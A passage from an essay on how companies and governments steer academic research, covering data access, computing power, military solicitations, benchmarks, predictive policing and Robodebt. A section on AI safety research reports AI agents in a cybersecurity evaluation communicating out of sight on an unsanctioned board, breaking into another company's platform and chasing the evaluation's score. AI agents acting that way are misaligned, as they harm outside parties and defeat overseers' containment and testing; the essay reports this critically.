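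A newer project protects researchers from interference with their results. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, runs it with a grant from Meta. In 2024 its *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being* invited studies of Instagram and the emotional health of teenagers and young adults. Before anyone collects data, an independent editorial board picks the studies and commits to publishing them, so Meta cannot block unwelcome findings. Meta reviews requests for data without seeing the researchers' names or hypotheses. The center's *Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* lists four studies, at Stanford, Carleton, Princeton and Adelaide.

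Meta decides what data researchers can have. Under its *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026), they get mostly times and counts, such as when a session began and when the participant viewed, liked or commented on something. They cannot get the text or images of posts, the content of adverts, demographic information or "any inferred metrics". Each consent from a participant covers at most 30 days. Researchers may ask for more variables, but Meta can refuse for an open-ended list of reasons, including trade secrets and effects on its own operations.

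With these data, a researcher can study whether late-night use is linked to low mood, but not whether seeing dieting posts is. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's own staff found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. This doesn't show that the content caused the problems, so outside researchers would want to study it further.

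Privacy is a serious objection to sharing the posts themselves, because the people who wrote them have not agreed to take part. A label such as "dieting" would reveal much less, but the ban on inferred metrics seems to exclude labels too. Researchers could ask teenagers to record their own screens, but this would be slower and would probably produce a smaller, less typical sample.

### Computing power

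Computing power is easier to replace than a platform's records because a university can buy it, but most universities have little money to do so. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models, and companies use thousands of them. Eighty-five percent of the respondents had no budget for renting more from a cloud provider. The computing used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months, a rate that would increase it almost 800-fold during a four-year doctorate.

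Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, universities alone produced one, and the two collaborated on five, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The count comes from the research group Epoch AI, which selects models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art. This favours expensive models, so the figures are weak evidence of universities' share of AI research as a whole.

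Limited computing power mainly keeps academics from studying questions that require training a large model more than once. For example, to learn whether a certain kind of training data makes a model flatter its users, a researcher could train one model with that data and an otherwise identical model without it. A leading company can do this with full-size models, but an academic has to use small ones and hope that the result holds for larger ones.

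More computing does not guarantee more influence, as the title of *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) indicates. In 2025, fewer than 12 percent of the papers from leading language-technology conferences that reported their GPU count used nine or more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found only a modest link between citations and the number of GPUs, but a stronger link between citations and total processing speed. However, citations cover only published papers, so they leave out projects that researchers never started.

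Skilled developers can partly make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely through careful selection of its training data.

### Access to models

Academics who cannot build a leading model can still study a company's, usually by sending it prompts through an API and paying for each use. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, and they withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much large developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

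A researcher can use an API to test whether a model gives men and women different career advice. Finding out why is much harder without access to the training data or the model's internal workings. Researchers can download some models and examine them directly, but the results may not apply to the products most people use. Neither method lets researchers see how millions of people use a chatbot or what happens to them afterwards, because the company controls those records.

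Some companies give scientists free use of their models. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, announced in May 2025, offered selected researchers up to $20,000 in credits over six months, with a focus on biology and the life sciences. This could make a project possible for a laboratory with no cloud budget. But a biologist with Claude credits will naturally look for a problem that Claude can help with, which is how technology-first research starts. The credits are also of little help to someone who wants to study the company, because they cover use of the model but not access to records of how other people use it.

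### Jobs and the CSCW keynote

Researchers can get access to a company's data, computing power and models by working for it, but the company then decides what they may publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies' scientists generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval for their papers. They describe a case in which four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual-reality headsets. The employees also said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children. Meta replied that any deletion of data would have been to protect minors' privacy.

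Fewer new researchers may now be taking this route. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates took academic jobs, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report. Companies have also cut research on technology and society. In 2026 Microsoft closed its Social Media Collective, a well-known group in that field.

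Companies' control of data, computing power and models was the background to a dispute over the 2026 meeting of CSCW, a conference on how people use computers to work together. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind gave the keynote. According to *Industrial Illusions* (Prochaska, 2026), Morris argued that academics should adapt to a future in which the leading AI labs drive research, or be left behind. The suggested topics included relationships between people and AI, and AI systems that direct human workers.

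Prochaska, a critic of the argument, thought Morris meant well and that the topics were worth studying. But Prochaska saw an implied threat that scholars who ignored the labs' agenda would become irrelevant, and asked what academics would get in return when jobs were scarce and DeepMind's sponsorship of the conference was worth between $5,000 and $10,000.

Morris's advice makes sense if AI is changing how people work together, because the field studies cooperation. But companies own many of the best records of AI directing workers or serving as a companion to users. Researchers who move to these topics will need companies' permission more often than before, unless they recruit their own participants.

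Prochaska used AI to make a rough count of conference papers from their titles and abstracts. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of papers about AI rose from 19 to 31 percent at CSCW and from 19 to 42 percent at CHI, a larger conference with more company sponsors. About 24 percent of CSCW's AI papers were critical of AI in both years, while at CHI the critical share rose from 7 to 13 percent. Prochaska connects the less critical tone at CHI with industry's agenda. The count only partly supports this, because criticism became more common at CHI as the number of AI papers grew.

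### Research on AI safety

AI safety research is a test of how far companies' priorities shape a field, because companies are both its subject and some of its most cited authors. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six US universities, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies' work focused on the period before release, especially on testing models and on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended. Only the universities still paid much attention to ethics and bias.

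Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Four percent of company papers matched, against 6 percent of academic ones. They say companies "severely neglect" these topics, but universities do only slightly better on this measure. The search was crude. It counted "hospital" and "clinician" as medical words but not "patient", and a paper could match "financial" without being about risk. The dataset also left out system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model. Safety and reliability work made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

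The individual topics are more revealing, though the numbers are small. About 1.6 percent of company papers and 0.8 percent of academic ones studied errors such as invented facts and faulty code. For misinformation and related abuses, the shares were 0.5 percent and 1.5 percent. Fixing errors gives a company a better product to sell, while a study of how its model spreads falsehoods may bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. No paper in the persuasion group, from companies or universities, dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots.

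Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an advocacy body whose members take no money from large technology companies, made a similar complaint about funding in October 2026. Its *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* argued that money was moving to "long-term, speculative threats" while research on discrimination, disinformation and job losses lacked funding. In its survey of members, 72 percent of independent AI researchers named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier. The Coalition's announcement does not give the number of respondents, and its members are likely to be among the researchers most frustrated with companies.

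The Coalition is probably right that some research on present harms has lost funding, since its members describe targeted cuts by the US government. But the risk that advanced AI systems will escape human control during their work is no longer "speculative". In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

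The break-in shows that research done before release can concern a present harm, because the agents were still being tested when they attacked another company. It is not evidence that AI will cause a global catastrophe, or that funders have struck the right balance. Pursuing a score instead of the intended goal is usually called reward hacking, which Strauss and colleagues included among the deployment topics they described as neglected. Researchers who worry about catastrophe and those who worry about discrimination need much the same records from companies, showing what AI systems did.

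### Who keeps the veto

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives national regulators the final decision on whether a platform must share data with researchers. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and study risks to society that the act covers. If the regulator approves, the platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that objects must propose an alternative, and the regulator then decides.

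Under this system, Meta could still object to sharing what teenagers saw, but it could not use its own user guide to settle the matter. The act gives researchers a right to data but not to change people's feeds, so they would still need a platform's cooperation for experiments like those of 2020. The data they receive may also be inaccurate, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that errors like the one Giglietto found may recur as requests under the act increase.

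The act was not written for AI developers in general. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to these developers' usage records: academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, the proposal would protect companies from some legal liability, since the records could be used against them in court. That protection might be hard to justify to people harmed by a product.

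Public computing resources let researchers run projects that need only computing power without a company's permission. The US government's pilot for a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, Allen and Taufer report. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. But someone still has to decide who gets the computing time. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the time. Large federal programmes with short deadlines, such as the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, may also favour well-staffed institutions. Public computing also doesn't give researchers access to data on what a company's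 users saw or did.

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

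These terms are better than those of the 2020 election study in one respect, because METR's staff at Anthropic can look around for themselves and don't have to guess which question to ask. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority to be there, METR is at Anthropic by invitation. But METR can publish, while bank examiners' reports are usually confidential.

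The companies also chose evaluators who specialise in how models behave and what they can do. An economist studying layoffs or a psychologist studying lonely teenagers would still have to ask the company for data, and the company could refuse.

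## How governments steer research and fund studies of systems they run

Governments pay for more academic research than companies do, mostly through public solicitations. The Department of Defense has the largest research budget in the US government and accounted for 41.2 percent of federal spending on research and development in 2022, as Widder, Gururaja and Suchman report in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024). Less than a tenth of the department's share went to basic and applied research, and most of the rest went to developing military systems. But the budget is so large that even a small part of it can matter a great deal to a university. The department supplies 42 percent of research funding at Carnegie Mellon, a leading university for AI.

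### From a military need to an academic proposal

In March 2010 DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research, published a solicitation for a programme called Mind's Eye. The army wanted to watch an area without putting a soldier there, so DARPA asked for a "smart camera" that could ride on an unmanned vehicle. It divided the problem into tasks that a university could work on. The camera had to recognise simple actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, after seeing only a few labelled examples. It also had to learn what was normal in a scene. If a person carried a box into a building and came out without it, the camera had to infer that the person had left the box inside.

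A computer vision group could answer DARPA's call with a proposal on recognising actions in video, which it may have wanted to study anyway. Its papers could describe a general method, test it on clips of people walking and lifting things, and never mention a checkpoint. The group would still have accepted DARPA's account of the problem. People who live near the checkpoint might say that the problem is the checkpoint itself, or that soldiers misread ordinary behaviour, but neither view would fit the call.

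Widder and colleagues discuss Mind's Eye in a study of 7,187 Defense Department grant documents from 2007 to 2023. Many of the calls they examined were for "basic research", which the department defines as the pursuit of knowledge without specific applications in mind. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. Another basic research call, for historically Black colleges and universities, listed artillery targeting as a possible use of work on laser sensing.

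The label "basic research" matters because some academics will do basic research for the military but will not work on weapons. Widder and colleagues argue that the label gives these academics "moral wiggle room". Carnegie Mellon draws a similar line between weapons and other research, and it classed Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not fitted any weapons to it.

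The solicitations often use an argument that Widder and colleagues call "one small problem". An agency praises a method's success, says that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this, so both the success and the failure become reasons for more funding. In a 2021 call, for example, an agency said that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had achieved "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

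The agencies sometimes rejected a method. In 2017 and 2018 they complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) and forbade it in several calls. By 2021 they predicted in one call that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. Widder and colleagues rightly object that the call cited no evidence, but the prediction has held up well, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five years later.

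Widder and colleagues describe the enlistment as mutual because academics also influence the calls. New techniques appeared in calls soon after they became popular in universities. In successive versions of a 2013 call for social science, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. Similarly, the fellowship's neuroscience topic in 2016 included devices linking brains to machines to help people recover from brain injuries, but later versions called for such devices to connect soldiers with AI systems. This arrangement gives researchers money for methods they already like and brings more people to work on the military's problems.

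The study is a close reading of selected documents, which its authors call indicative, not comprehensive. They examined calls and not the research that followed, so they cannot show that anyone changed topic. Military language may sometimes be a formality. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI pioneer quoted in Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), said that researchers in the 1970s had to explain the military relevance of their projects but knew almost nothing about the military. He said DARPA's staff found these explanations silly and wrote their own, which were not included in Stanford's copies of the proposals.

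### Cold War physics

Historians have argued for decades over whether military money changed what physicists studied or merely paid for it. The military supplied 96 percent of the funding for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman that Kaiser (2020) reproduces in *Cold War Classroom*. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Forman argued that this money had redirected the field towards instruments and techniques useful for weapons. He thought physicists were mistaken in believing that they still chose their own problems. Hashimoto (1998) explains in *Science after 1940* that part of his evidence was a comparison with atomic physics in Europe, where researchers were less preoccupied with devices.

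Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, replied that physics flourished and became more diverse under military patronage. The money supported particle physics, which had little to do with weapons, as well as weapons-related fields such as microelectronics. Kevles also questioned whether there was a "true" physics from which the military could have diverted anyone. Fluid mechanics, for instance, has always taken problems from ships and aircraft. In *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), the historian Joan Lisa Bromberg later examined the papers of physicists in the fields Forman had used as examples and showed that they worked on military devices and fundamental questions at the same time.

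Kevles is right that there is no neutral physics to use as a baseline, but one can still ask who benefited from the choice of topics without assuming that a purer choice existed. Bromberg's evidence counts against the claim that military money made physicists abandon fundamental work. It is less informative about fundamental questions that were unrelated to any device and so may have attracted no money. The European comparison is suggestive, though European physicists also had less money of any kind after the war.

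Another historian, Roger Geiger, accepted that defence money may have distorted university research but argued that its absence would have distorted it more, because there would have been far less research. Stuart Leslie, a historian of engineering, complained that the real harm was the lost opportunities to do things differently, though he acknowledged that nobody can measure them. Geiger's argument is a good one about the amount of research, but it doesn't answer Leslie's complaint.

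By the late 1960s students and some academics were protesting military money on campus. Congress responded with the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which barred the Defense Department from funding research not directly related to a military function. The amendment was meant to limit the military's role in science, but it also gave researchers and officials a strong reason to present whatever they were doing as military. This probably explains some of the justifications Feigenbaum remembered.

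### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Modern grant records allow a narrower test of how funders influence research than the Cold War, where we can't observe what would have happened under a different funder. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, accepts proposals on most health topics and also publishes targeted calls for work on a particular disease, population or method. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data on these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move scientists away from their usual work. If scientists answer calls further from their usual work only when the awards are larger, the extra money is the price of getting them to change topic.

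Getting scientists to change topic is expensive. In a 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published paper's abstract gives no such figure but still concludes that even a marginal change of topic takes a substantial amount of funding "in expectation", which means weighted by the chance of winning it. Most applicants fail, and to a scientist with a one-in-five chance, an extra $100,000 is worth only $20,000.

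According to a summary by ACSH, an American science advocacy group, the study found that scientists wanted an award about 65 percent larger than they might have received for staying with their own topic. The draft reported a fourfold increase, but the figures may differ only because the 65 percent is for a smaller change of topic. ACSH also reports that winners published 16 to 24 percent more, and that many returned to their old interests when the grant ended.

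Scientists therefore do not always change topic when funding is available, at least in medicine, where a change can require new equipment and newly trained staff. A machine-learning researcher who only has to download another dataset may switch more easily. An agency can also change a field without getting anyone to switch, by funding people who already work near its topic, much as in industrial selection. Myers also found that targeted calls seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

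### Steering through measurement

An agency can also steer a field by deciding how to score its results. DARPA did little of this in the early decades of AI. Its policy was to "Fund people, not projects!" Some 20 or 30 leading researchers would meet for a few days to help it plan the next year or two. By the late 1980s, too many of the researchers' promises had failed, and much of the funding was gone.

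Koch and Peterson describe how competitions replaced this system. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed the first step. DARPA would set a task, each team would write a program to do it, and DARPA would test the programs on recordings the teams had not heard. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, and all the teams had to share their methods. This kind of test became known as a benchmark.

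In the first competition, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN Technologies narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon program based on rules of language. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering". DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach won easily. The two results largely settled a years-long argument among researchers.

The measure was crude, since a program that transcribed "I did not see him" as "I did see him" got four of the five words right while reversing the meaning. But it gave DARPA a clear idea of what it was buying, and it let researchers with unfashionable methods win. Other parts of AI, including computer vision, soon adopted benchmarks, and companies began to sponsor them.

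Researchers paid less attention to qualities that the benchmarks did not measure. In the early years of machine learning, papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so programs that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs. Koch and Peterson also analysed 90,000 AI papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that after 2013, research on neural networks grew rapidly while work on rival methods stagnated. Some of those rival methods were easier to explain or needed less data. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a field with one main approach and one main standard of success.

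DARPA was only partly responsible for this. Benchmarks coexisted with a wide range of methods for about 25 years, and neural networks pulled ahead when researchers gained access to large datasets and fast graphics chips. Companies then paid to make the networks bigger. Koch and Peterson worry about the effects, but they also offer one of the better arguments for government steering. They argue that AI's most dramatic progress came after outsiders began to set its agenda, and largely because they did.

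A benchmark can only compare answers to the question its designers chose. A test of how well programs recognise people in video will show which program makes the fewest mistakes, but not whether those people object to being filmed. A researcher who studied that question would have no benchmark score to report.

### Computer vision and surveillance patents

Much of computer vision concerns people. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) collected more than 19,000 papers that the field's leading conference published between 1990 and 2020, along with more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Nature published a version of the study in 2025. Some of its figures come from a small sample that the researchers read closely, and others from an automated search of the whole collection.

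Six researchers read 100 computer vision papers and 100 patents. They found that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people, including their homes and streets. Seventy-one percent of the papers and 65 percent of the patents dealt specifically with bodies or body parts, such as faces. Only one paper and one patent were limited to non-human subjects. The researchers drew the sample only from papers published since 2010 that at least one patent had cited, so it does not represent computer vision as a whole.

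For the whole collection, the researchers listed words that indicate human data and counted any patent containing at least one of them as a surveillance patent. Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that patents had cited, 50 percent were linked to a surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79 percent of 2,327 papers. The number of linked papers rose from about 330 to about 1,840, which is the "more than five-fold" increase that the study reports. Most of the increase comes from 3.5-fold growth in the number of papers that patents cited, and the rest from the higher share linked to surveillance patents.

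"Surveillance" is a broad term here. It could cover a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians or for a system that finds faces so that a camera can focus. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has used a narrower category limited to algorithms, such as face recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups. It notes that even these algorithms often have harmless commercial uses, such as tagging people in photos.

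A patent that cites a paper does not prove that the inventor needed the paper, that anyone built the invention or that the police bought it. Nor does it show who paid for the research. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, lists Microsoft as the institution that produced the most papers linked to surveillance patents, followed by Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Both universities have a long history of military funding, but Microsoft does not depend on government grants.

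The study is more convincing on how researchers describe their work. Kalluri and colleagues found papers that counted human beings as "objects". One described its method as classifying objects and did not mention people in its text, though a figure included labels such as "person sitting" in tiny print. A reviewer who read only the text might not think to ask about the people.

### When the agency is also the user

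In the 1960s the Defense Department wanted to know whether the research it funded had helped to produce weapons. Its study, Project Hindsight, found that basic research had contributed very little. The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund basic research, then commissioned a study called TRACES, which found that basic research had been essential to several innovations. Hashimoto comments that what the client wants tends to influence such studies. The results could differ without anyone falsifying anything, because Hindsight looked back about 20 years and TRACES looked back further, which gave basic research more time to prove useful.

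A later case from Los Angeles involved the public more directly. In the 2000s the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, the mathematicians George Mohler and Andrea Bertozzi, and other researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and nearby universities began to model burglary the way seismologists model aftershocks. The National Science Foundation and military research offices helped pay for the work, and the Los Angeles Police Department provided crime records. In 2012 Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, a company that sold the resulting software to police departments.

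The model divides a city into small boxes. The expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μₙ is the box's long-run rate and the sum covers every past crime there, at times tᵢ. Each crime temporarily raises the risk of more. On average it triggers θ further crimes, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The only information that goes in is when and where the police recorded a crime. Nothing in the equation refers to broken street lights, unemployment or the way officers treat residents.

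Mohler and colleagues (2015) reported a field test of the model in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*. Each day, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a map from either the algorithm or a police crime analyst, chosen at random. Both maps marked boxes about 500 feet across for extra patrols. In this trial and a similar one in Kent, England, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, accounting for the time officers spent in the boxes. Patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect.

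Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most police departments have for any of their practices. The results still call for caution because two of the researchers had a financial interest in the product. Also, finding a significant effect for one map but not the other does not establish that the two effects differed significantly.

The trial compared two ways of deciding where to send police officers. It could not show whether residents would have been better off with brighter streets, help for repeat burglary victims or fewer patrols, because no division tried these. It measured recorded crime but not how many innocent people officers stopped. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) later studied arrests from the trial and found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of those arrested between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used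 the analysts' maps. This is reassuring only if the analysts' maps were fair, because the comparison would also find no difference if both maps sent officers to the same over-policed streets.

In its 2018 report *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group based in the Skid Row area, called on the LAPD to abandon predictive policing rather than correct it. The coalition also campaigned against LASER, a separate programme in which the police scored individuals and put some on lists of "chronic offenders". A US Justice Department grant had helped start LASER, and the research firm that worked with the police on it also evaluated it.

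In March 2019, after months of public pressure, the police department's inspector general reported that officers had chosen people for the lists inconsistently. Many of those listed had few or no arrests for violent crime. Problems with the data kept the inspector general from determining whether PredPol had reduced crime. The department ended LASER that spring and dropped PredPol in April 2020. Its chief, Michel Moore, blamed the cost of the software during the pandemic, while the coalition credited its own campaign. Both may have mattered, since an unpopular program is easier to cut.

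The complaint about governments studying their own systems only partly applies to Los Angeles. Federal agencies paid for the mathematics, but a city police department used it, so the funders had no software of their own to defend. However, the police controlled what researchers could test and had no reason to offer a trial that might show the police should do less.

Australia's automated welfare scheme, Robodebt, is a clearer example of an agency paying for a study of itself. From 2015 to 2019 the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while claiming benefits. The government then demanded repayment. The scheme, which used simple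 arithmetic rather than AI, was unlawful and affected more than 400,000 people.

In 2017 the department responsible hired the consulting firm PwC to review the programme for almost A$1 million. PwC drafted a report that identified problems but never delivered a final version, and the department paid anyway. The public learned the details only when a royal commission investigated the programme and reported in 2023. The commission could compel witnesses to testify, which a university researcher who depended on the department for data could not have done.

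### The case for government steering

An elected government has a better claim than a company or a committee of professors to decide how to spend public research money, because voters can remove it and legislators can question its budget. In the 1940s the politician Harley Kilgore made this case against Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research and wanted a similar civilian agency. Kilgore objected that a few scientists from elite universities had controlled the wartime programme, and he and his supporters wanted something more democratic. The dispute helped delay the creation of the National Science Foundation until 1950.

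Government solicitations are also public. Widder and colleagues could download thousands of them from a government website, whereas nobody outside the companies has a comparable record of what technology firms ask academics to do. Citizens can find out what an agency wants from researchers and occasionally change it, as the protests that led to the Mansfield Amendment did.

Defence agencies have also paid for technology that almost everyone now uses. The internet grew out of a network that DARPA funded. A computer that MIT developed for air defence led to IBM's airline reservation system. DARPA could support such work partly because it made large grants, often about ten times the size of the National Science Foundation's, to a few promising researchers.

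These are remembered successes, and they don't show what the same money would have produced elsewhere. Military requirements could also make technology worse for civilian use. Hashimoto writes that Bell Laboratories developed silicon transistors to meet the military's needs, while Japanese firms concentrated on germanium ones for consumer goods. Televisions don't have to survive strong radiation, and equipment that could was often too expensive to sell.

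The democratic argument is also limited, because an election gives a government the right to choose its priorities, but officials can't learn from the result whether a particular system works or how it affects people whose votes they don't need. People who live near a foreign checkpoint, for example, cannot vote in US elections, and people on benefits are usually a minority in their own country.

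### Changes since 2025

Since 2025 the US government has steered research more openly, by cancelling projects as well as choosing new ones. In March 2025 the Defense Department announced it was ending 91 social science studies, on subjects such as migration and climate change. In April the National Science Foundation said it was terminating awards that did not match its priorities, including those on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. Private funders can replace only part of the lost money, and evidence on earlier federal cuts suggests they may want different results.

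An executive order of August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, requires senior political appointees to review new solicitations and awards for consistency with the agency's priorities and the national interest. Peer reviewers can still advise, but the appointees must not routinely defer to them. The order also directs agencies to write grant terms that let them cancel an award when it no longer serves their priorities.

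The democratic argument makes this hard to condemn outright, because the appointees answer to an elected president and the professors on review panels do not. But Congress is also elected, and it had approved much of the money. Cancelling a project halfway through also wastes the money already spent, and it may deter other researchers from studying the topic more effectively than any solicitation could. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that NIH had illegally terminated hundreds of grants. Two months later the Supreme Court let the terminations stand for now, mainly because it thought disputes over grant money probably belonged in a different court.

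In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a large programme that directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-driven research. His order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 challenges that the mission could address, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. This is plainly technology-first, since the choice of AI came before the choice of problems. The problems may still be important. Physicists, for example, were working on fusion long before anyone suggested that AI could help.

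Anthropic has committed $150 million to the Genesis Mission, whose agenda the government has set. The government's role does little to check the company's own preferences, because both want scientists to use AI. Neither has much reason to pay for a study of whether some of the challenges need AI. Their interests coincide, as the growers' and the university's did in the case of the tomato harvester.

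In cryptography, the government has reportedly tried to slow research instead. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies had disclosed to the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

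The NSA has a legitimate reason to worry, because criminals and foreign governments could use a published weakness before anyone repairs it. It also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into other countries', so it may benefit when a weakness stays secret. Academics faced this problem in 1980, when the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that it would not fund part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it instead.

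The agency could then influence the research through a grant. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their own research, so the agency had to ask the companies. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. For now, the restrictions prevent most academic cryptographers from checking the unpublished findings or helping with repairs.

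## How a social problem becomes a technical task

After a funder has chosen a subject, a research team must turn it into a task a computer can do. The team usually starts from a complaint and sets a goal. It then picks something measurable to stand in for the goal, finds a dataset that records it, and builds a model that scores well on those data. If the score is high enough, the team calls the model a solution. Reviewers can easily check the score but seldom see the choices behind it.

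Suppose customers complain that a shop's sales staff are unfriendly. The manager decides to hire more personable people, but the shop has no records of who is personable. It does have sales figures, so a data scientist trains a model to predict how much each applicant would sell. The model may predict sales accurately but give higher scores to pushy applicants, whom the customers would like even less.

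### How a car-loan company defined quality

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) uses a similar hiring example, but its main evidence comes from six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company. One author worked there as a data scientist in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. The paper describes a project at CarCorp (a pseudonym), a subsidiary that collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to dealers.

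CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant, with some looking at the potential buyer's salary and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could arrange a loan for the buyer. Since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each buyer with the dealer most likely to approve them.

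The data scientists then found that few dealers had told CarCorp whom they approved, and the others had little reason to start. But CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team tried to predict scores for the rest. The scores came as ranges, such as 476–525, and the ranges varied by supplier. Business analysts simplified the task by pointing out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so a good lead came to mean someone with a score above 500.

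Many people had credit scores between 476 and 525, and the models sorted them only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by postcode did not help, and the team could not find out whether a paid dataset would help without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project. One analyst blamed the difficulty of telling low scores apart, since people have bad credit for thousands of reasons. By then he was explaining why the team could not predict credit scores, although the project's original aim had been to keep dealers happy.

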